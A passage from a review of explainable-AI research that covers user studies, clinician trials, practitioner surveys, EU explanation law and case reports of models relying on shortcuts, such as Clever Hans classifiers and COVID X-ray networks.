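*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which had either two features or eight, and others saw only its predictions. Every version gave the same predictions for all but one apartment.

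In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001), so they understood it at least in Lipton's sense of being able to simulate it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model (p = 0.5), although following it exactly would have made them more accurate.

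The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who did not, even though the formula showed the rule that caused the error. The effect was small in both experiments. The reported statistics for the first correspond to a difference of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.31), and a repetition with 750 people and typical US prices gave 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50).

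Most people know enough about apartments to find one with three bathrooms and one bedroom odd. The remaining experiments suggest that seeing the formula kept them from noticing. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its errors better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the harm from showing the formula.

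### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and surveyed another 197 people with machine-learning experience. Participants examined a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had either SHAP charts or the charts of an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model.

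The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as might happen when someone fills in missing values. The charts therefore showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists questioned it. One data scientist said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average they noticed about 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

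In the survey, about half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable (p < 0.001), but they were no less confident in the explanations, raised no more suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of the participants leaned towards deploying the model, and fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any type of chart meant.

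This survey had no group without explanations. A second team led by Kaur added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income data. The group without tools had some hints but had to write code for most of the charts they wanted. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

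| Tool | People | Average time | Correct answers | Difference from no tool, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% | |
| Charts of an explainable boosting machine | 24 | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% | −15.0 (−25.3 to −4.8) |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% | −16.8 (−25.7 to −7.9) |
| Interactive tool with an explainable boosting machine | 22 | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% | −18.3 (−30.0 to −6.6) |
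| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% | −17.5 (−28.6 to −6.3) |

Each question had five options, two of them correct, so random guessing would score 40%. People with tools did hardly better. Many of them were probably not guessing, though, because the researchers had made two of the wrong options tempting. One matched the most eye-catching part of a chart, and the other matched common beliefs about income. Tool users chose the third wrong option, which had no such appeal, 15% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

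The group without tools spent more than four times as long on the questions, and writing code required them to look at the data. Everyone received the same $25, so answering quickly did not reduce their pay. The experiment shows that people can rely on ready-made charts instead of working carefully, but it does not show that they would still do worse if they spent equal time with the charts.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

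Regulators have hoped that clinicians would recognise a faulty model from its explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They published the results in the medical journal JAMA as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, and the clinicians' accuracy on these, 73%, was the baseline. Six came with predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and some from biased ones. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or older. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians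 also saw heat maps.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, reports that the loss without heat maps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

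An example heat map in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* highlights the patient's bones, whose density reveals age, and leaves out the lungs, even though any clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs. Jabbour said the team had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model and disregard it. Here the explanation correctly showed a fault in the model, but the experts still did not act on it.

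### Trials in which explanations helped doctors

A trial with dermatologists had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a network trained partly on dermatologists' annotations. The network labels the visible signs that distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole and marks where they are, so the method is specific to dermatology. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with help from the network's predictions alone, and later diagnosed the same images with its explanations as well.

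The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain of 2.8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 5.0, p = 0.013) amounts to less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist, on average. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the gain could come from practice or from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider memory an unlikely cause, because radiology studies found that physicians rarely recognise images they have seen before. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from these order effects.

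Ordinary heat maps added less in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, they read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The two studies differ in too many other ways to credit the dermatologists' larger gain to explanations in their own vocabulary. The review classed only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, and the most rigorous of these tested 118 people who were not medical experts.

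Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count doesn't account for the size of the studies or their effects, but it makes a large, general benefit unlikely.

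Some of the positive results may come from persuasion rather than better judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

An explanation can change how many of a physician's decisions are correct without making the physician better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a physician and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each case. An explanation makes the physician accept the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is correct. If the AI is right in all 100 cases, the explanation adds 10 correct decisions. If the AI is right in 80, the explanation adds 8 correct decisions and 2 wrong ones, a net gain of 6. If the AI is right in only 20, there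 is a net loss of 6.

### Citations as explanations

Language models can also support an answer with citations, which readers can check but which do not describe how the model reached the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

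The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%). They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they used the advice depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%; 21% to 48%) | 93 of 121 (77%; 68% to 85%) |
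| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%; 79% to 100%) | 8 of 23 (35%; 17% to 53%) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, but the difference is large. When the citations seemed supportive, physicians made better use of correct advice but were much worse at resisting wrong advice. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the trial can't show how much of the overall gain came from them. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the sources were supportive, and some may have read them generously because they found the answer convincing for other reasons, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

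### Pooled results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

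AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the broadest recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is indirect because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons and call these analyses exploratory. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about SHAP scores or heat maps for a medical classifier.

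*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. In one, they had to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, they judged the sentiment of a text. The reanalysis estimates that if the explanations had let people use all the information in the texts, they could have improved on the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% in the deception task and 15% in the sentiment task. People may therefore have room to improve, but an explanation has to help them find what the AI missed.

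### Subject knowledge and machine-learning knowledge

None of these trials gave the same misleading explanation to experts and lay people, so the evidence on expertise is indirect. Knowledge of the subject offers less protection than one might hope. The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew where pneumonia occurs, and the people pricing apartments knew what a normal apartment looks like, but neither group used this knowledge well when they saw a model's prediction. The dermatologists with more years of experience did not benefit more from explanations (correlation −0.08, p = 0.55).

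Subject knowledge does help people judge the prediction itself, as it helped the testers of dog-breed classifiers described earlier. Jabbour's clinicians had a harder task, since they misjudged 27% of the diagnoses even without AI. An expert who already knows the answer can easily reject a bad prediction but hardly needs the model. In uncertain cases, where advice is most useful, the expert has less knowledge to check it against.

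Knowing machine learning helps a little. In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues found that people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less inclined to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations (correlation −0.17) and the model (−0.27) were reasonable. These correlations account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. The spike in the age chart worried one participant with two months of experience, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

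The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People who had spent more hours with interpretation tools were somewhat less likely to choose the wrong answer that a chart made tempting, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation. Experience had no detectable effect on whether people settled for a quick answer.

### Why people accept misleading explanations

One proposed mechanism is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A data scientist in the 2020 study reasoned that SHAP was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". The rearranged charts test this idea because they looked as professional as the real ones but had the wrong content. People rated the model as equally ready for use with either kind of chart, which fits the idea. But the wrong charts lowered their confidence in the model, so they did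 not ignore the content entirely.

People also accept explanations that agree with what they already believe, a form of confirmation bias. One participant who saw the rearranged charts still told a coherent story, in which a married, college-educated person with a full-time job would earn a lot. This story came from general knowledge about incomes and would have fitted many different charts. Expertise may make the problem worse, since someone who knows a subject well can think of more reasons why a feature might matter.

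The evidence for confirmation bias here is mostly such remarks and the tempting answers in the 2024 experiment. To measure it properly, researchers would have to record people's views before showing them explanations that agree or disagree with those views. The CORA trial recorded first answers, and its results show that confirmation bias is not the whole explanation. When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians whose first answer was right gave it up in 15 of 23 cases.

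A third difficulty is that many explanations give people no way to check the answer. A heat map would likely highlight the lungs whether the model has correctly detected pneumonia or misread a healthy lung. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either would alone. People can check citations, at least in part, but this doesn't catch every wrong answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question judged that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

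Checking also takes effort, and Kaur and colleagues explain their 2024 results by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention stop searching once they find an answer that seems good enough. The static charts were easy to use, which encouraged quick conclusions. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people explore more, but participants found them tiring and did no better with them. Lower confidence was associated with higher accuracy (correlation −0.25), which suggests that a tool's ease of use is a poor measure of its value.

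### Short tasks and artificial cases

When researchers randomly decide who sees an explanation, they can attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation, at least for those people and cases. They can be less sure that the same difference would appear in ordinary work. The clinicians in Jabbour's study completed an online survey about patients they could not examine, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. The dermatologists had no patient histories, and half of their images showed melanoma, whereas most of the spots dermatologists examine in practice are clearly harmless.

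Experiments with artificial cases can make people seem better or worse at using explanations than they are in practice. The biased models in the JAMA experiment produced unusually obvious heat maps, so clinicians would probably have more trouble with a subtle fault. But a hospital physician might learn that a model overestimates pneumonia in the elderly after following up dozens of patients, while someone who reads a few cases in a survey has no chance to do so. Practitioners working on their own data also have more reason to be careful than participants paid a flat fee.

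Longer experience with a model could make people better or worse at using its explanations. A radiologist who works with one model for a year may learn which of its heat maps to distrust, or may stop looking at them because the model is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their pooled results do not establish long-term effects on learning or skill retention. Auditing a model for days also differs from reading an explanation beside a diagnosis, because physicians can look for patterns across many cases and test their suspicions.

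## Surveys and interviews on explanations in practice

Surveys and interviews can reach people who have used explanations in their own projects, often for months, which few of the experiments above could do. But they record what people say they did and how helpful they found the explanations, so they are better evidence of how people use explanations than of whether the explanations help.

### What researchers publish and what people use

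Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have produced explanation methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. Rudin is one of the ten authors, so the paper is not an independent check on her case for interpretable models. To describe the field, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to these answers, 77% of the papers mainly contributed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness in some way. Only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study.

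The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. Errors at that rate matter most for rare features, because a language model that got 12% of its answers wrong at random would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. The model's real errors are probably not random, since it is easy to see whether a paper includes a user study, but 11% is still a rough figure, and it applies only to these conferences. The share was 19% to 20% in smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference, and researchers in human-computer interaction, whose conferences the review left out, run such studies more often.

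Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

| Answer | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
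| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 12 | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate correctness | 8 | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Said the method helped moderately or significantly | 26 | 76.5% |

Of the eight who did not evaluate correctness, five assumed the explanations were right because they matched what they expected. Such a match shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. The same is true of the most common check, comparison with expert knowledge.

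Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied, and only one said the method did not help at all. The 34 were not a random sample of users. If they had been, the true share who found explanations at least moderately helpful would lie between about 60% and 88%. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand. Only six of the 34 worked in industry, while 24 worked at universities, so the survey provides little evidence about companies. Another nine people had used only interpretable models, and all nine reported moderate or significant help. With groups this small, such a difference between them and the 34 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

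The intended audience was most often other machine-learning specialists (62%), followed by experts in other fields (50%) and non-experts (29%). Bhatt and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020 among organisations that deploy machine learning. Most explanations in use served engineers debugging a model, and few reached the people its decisions affected.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define the purpose of an explanation first and then test the explanation with the people it is meant for. One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that anyone could see whether deep learning's predictions improved, whereas research on explanations has no clear measure of progress. This slightly overstates the case, because planted faults and tests that predict a neuron's activity provide measurable targets. But success on those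 targets does not show that a physician or a loan officer will decide better, and on that question their reply seems right.

### How data scientists and domain experts compare their understanding

People in companies often discuss explanations in meetings. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists, from 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. They distinguish model builders, "model breakers" who know the field, the product or the law and look for faults, and consumers who use a model's output. One person may have more than one role.

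The exchange usually begins before there is a model. A data scientist in finance described asking business staff what they thought drove the outcome and going through the recorded variables with them. Later, builders and breakers put together test cases where they agree on how the model should behave. A physician's team met about every three weeks to discuss its models. Another interviewee in healthcare said that such discussions sometimes revealed a wrongly coded feature, or one that dominated the predictions, and sometimes led to a real discovery.

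Hong and colleagues conclude that much of this work consists of comparing mental models, which are people's differing ideas about what produces the outcome and how the software predicts it. An explanation gives people something definite to disagree about, but it does not settle who is right. One consultant used the word "superstitions" for his clients' beliefs, which he considered mostly true but mixed with some folk wisdom. Data scientists also have opinions about the correct answer, and these influence whether they respond to a disagreement by changing the model or by trying to persuade the expert.

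One head of machine learning said her team tested such beliefs by turning users' expectations into constraints on the model, for example that a higher grade average or admission-test score must never lower a prediction. Unlike a chart, the constraint holds for every applicant. If adding it makes the model much less accurate, the expectation may be wrong. She added that her team lacked good tools for finding out why a model had departed from an expectation.

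Experts also influence which explanations people see. A data scientist in healthcare said that a list of the ten most important features did not help doctors at all, because they wanted the five things they always look at. Her team worked with the doctors to select the information. This probably makes an explanation easier to act on, but it can also make the explanation less faithful to the model, because the doctors would not find out if the model relied mainly on a sixth measurement.

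The physician was at first reluctant to show colleagues explanations because he feared they would mistake a feature's importance for a cause of the disease. He changed his mind when he realised they already understood the difference. They knew, for example, that correcting a patient's heart rate does not cure the underlying illness. In the projects he knew of, people always read a case before they saw the computer's recommendation, so that it could not bias them.

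The interviewees had mixed opinions of attribution methods. One data scientist got very different results from LIME depending on the random seed. He found SHAP consistent but did not think consistency was enough.

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), a later interview study, suggests how people read these scores. It covers 14 medical doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study financial decisions. For features that interested them, 21 of the 26 looked at the sign of the score, for instance to see whether salary counted towards a loan approval. However, a positive SHAP score does not mean that a higher salary would raise the output further, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows.

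Hong and colleagues found their participants through acquaintances and referrals, and only one was a medical doctor, so the study mainly reports data scientists' accounts of what experts contribute. It describes how people in these companies worked in about 2020, before large language models were common. The researchers did not measure whether the meetings produced better models.

### What European law requires

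Many of Hong's interviewees named legal compliance as a reason for wanting explanations, but only three of the 34 people in the mostly academic survey did. In the European Union, the legal duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an automated decision about them.

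The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

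The explanation must also let the customer check that the data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully, according to the lawyer Helbing in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the company considers part of the information a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

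"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, while "concise and intelligible" limits how much of the model it can include. These requirements conflict less than they might seem to, because the customer needs only one decision explained, and that explanation can be both short and exact.

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties, but a 2026 amendment postponed many of them. The dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), except the date for Article 86, which comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and follows the original timetable.

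| Provision | Main requirement | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; for marking by some systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
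| Article 86 | Explain individual decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |

Article 50 concerns disclosure, so a company can comply with it without explaining how its model works. Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses a system, such as a bank or hospital. Only Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a right to the person affected. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This wording does not require a SHAP chart or any other account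 of the model's internal workings.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, leaves unchanged the dates of duties it does not specifically address. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading the right has existed since August. But section 1 of Chapter III sets the rules for which systems count as high-risk, and for the listed uses these rules apply only from December 2027, so a company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

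The right may also turn out to be narrow, because it does not apply where other EU law already provides for it, as Steptoe notes in an earlier guide, *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. A contribution published by the AlgoSoc research programme therefore expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. It could matter most when an employee makes the final decision after seeing a system's output, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

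Companies have little technical guidance on how to meet such a standard. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards meant to accompany the rules on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The 15 survey respondents who did not know how to check an explanation had a similar problem.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

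The Court's suggestion about changes in a customer's data raises a what-if question, which attributions are poorly suited to answer. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.4, and an applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The two small models from the first section both give this applicant a risk of 0.8 and a SHAP score of 0.15 for each feature.

| Change by the applicant | $0.5 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$ | $0.5 + 0.15\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2$ |
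|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, refused | 0.8, refused |
| $x_1$ becomes −1 | 0.2, accepted | 0.5, refused |
| Both become −1 | 0.8, refused | 0.2, accepted |

The scores are identical, but the advice that would help with one model fails with the other. The lender can produce the correct table without any interpretation method, by running the model three times. Counterfactual explanations automate this search, and Moshkovitz and colleagues praise them for their precisely stated aim. They also warn that a perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless, for example that an applicant would have got the loan had they been younger. That answer might still help an applicant who wants to complain about age discrimination.

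In a dispute, the company that provides the explanation also has an interest in the outcome. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues argued that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. When several methods and settings give different but defensible answers, the company can choose the one that suits it, and the customer has no way to object. The earlier examples of baselines and credit models show how much choice the company has.

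A company could also use explanations to deceive. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites demonstrations that a discriminatory model can be made to look fair when explained with LIME or SHAP. One way is to exploit the artificial cases on which both methods rely. A lender's model could use an applicant's ethnic group when a record looks genuine, but only income when the record combines values that never occur together in real life. LIME would then mostly describe the harmless income rule.

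Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, even if nobody is cheating. They call the reasoning fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations whatever protected group they belong to:

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = b).$$

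Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant features and $A$ the protected group. Somebody has to decide which features are relevant. For example, a gap in employment might reflect an applicant's reliability or how employers treat the applicant's group, and nobody can tell which from records alone. Telling them apart takes assumptions about causes, which an explanation method does not supply. By this argument, explanations cannot certify fairness, but a clear difference between groups could still be a good reason to investigate.

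An explanation may be enough for a customer with a simpler complaint. Someone who learns that their credit score rests on an unpaid bill from an address where they never lived can point out the mistake without understanding the model or trusting the company's choice of method, because customers know their own records better than data scientists do. A customer who suspects that the rule itself is unfair needs someone independent to run the model on real records, changing the group and holding the other data fixed where that makes sense, and compare the results.

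## Case reports of explanations read by experts

Specialists can check an explanation against what they know about their field, just as customers can check one against their own records. In most of the cases below, someone noticed that an explanation conflicted with knowledge of the field and then looked for the cause.

### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The best-known success needed no special expertise. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were highly accurate on test pictures, including pictures of horses.

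The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For the neural network, the maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming the photo's source. Nobody had noticed that the tag appeared mainly on horse pictures, since people seldom look through a whole training set.

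To test whether the tag affected the predictions, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heat maps, which can highlight a tag even when it doesn't affect a model's prediction.

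Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The neural network also used a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with SpRAy, a procedure that groups similar heat maps across a whole dataset. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heat maps highlighted the borders, where the software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

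### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learned if-then rules, included a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

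The rule nevertheless fit the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, that 25% would die without it, and that 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records learns to predict a 5% risk for asthma patients and an 11% risk for the others. It will do well on patients left out of training, because they received the same care. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and their death rate will rise to 25%.

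People found this pattern by reading a rule, without any post-hoc method. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and the team knew ways to correct it. But they could not tell whether the networks had learned other such patterns, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression, in which a person could change the weight for asthma.

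Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model has a separate curve for each feature, like the explainable boosting machines described earlier. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but recommended investigating further before changing these curves. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, states that the old neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule learner had produced no rule about it.

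Readers of the curves also noticed that the one for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that includes nearly all healthy adults. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as 0.

An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining without the asthma feature might not be enough, since the model could still identify many of the same patients from the wheezing noted in their records. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls such a model good for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under usual care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

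### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 others came from one US hospital. Any difference between the two sources could help a network predict the disease.

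The team also built a second dataset from one region of Spain and tested each network on the dataset it had not been trained on. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the AUC fell from about 0.99 on new images from familiar sources to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The gap could have arisen without any flaw in the models if doctors tended to publish X-rays with unusually clear signs of disease, making the first dataset easier. To test this, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also appeared with simpler models.

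Heat maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but often used the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look at these for signs of COVID-19. The heat-map method, a relative of integrated gradients, is complete and linear, so by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem its scores cannot by themselves show how the output would respond to a change. The researchers therefore tested the highlighted features by editing X-rays. They compared each edit with 1,000 random edits of the same size, because any crude change might affect the output. The last two columns below are calculated from their results for individual images.

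| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Change in odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the marker of a negative one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the marker of a positive one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

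The fall in accuracy on outside data revealed a problem, and the maps and edits helped identify it. An outside test alone can miss a shortcut that also works on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that relies partly on sex to predict the disease will score well on both.

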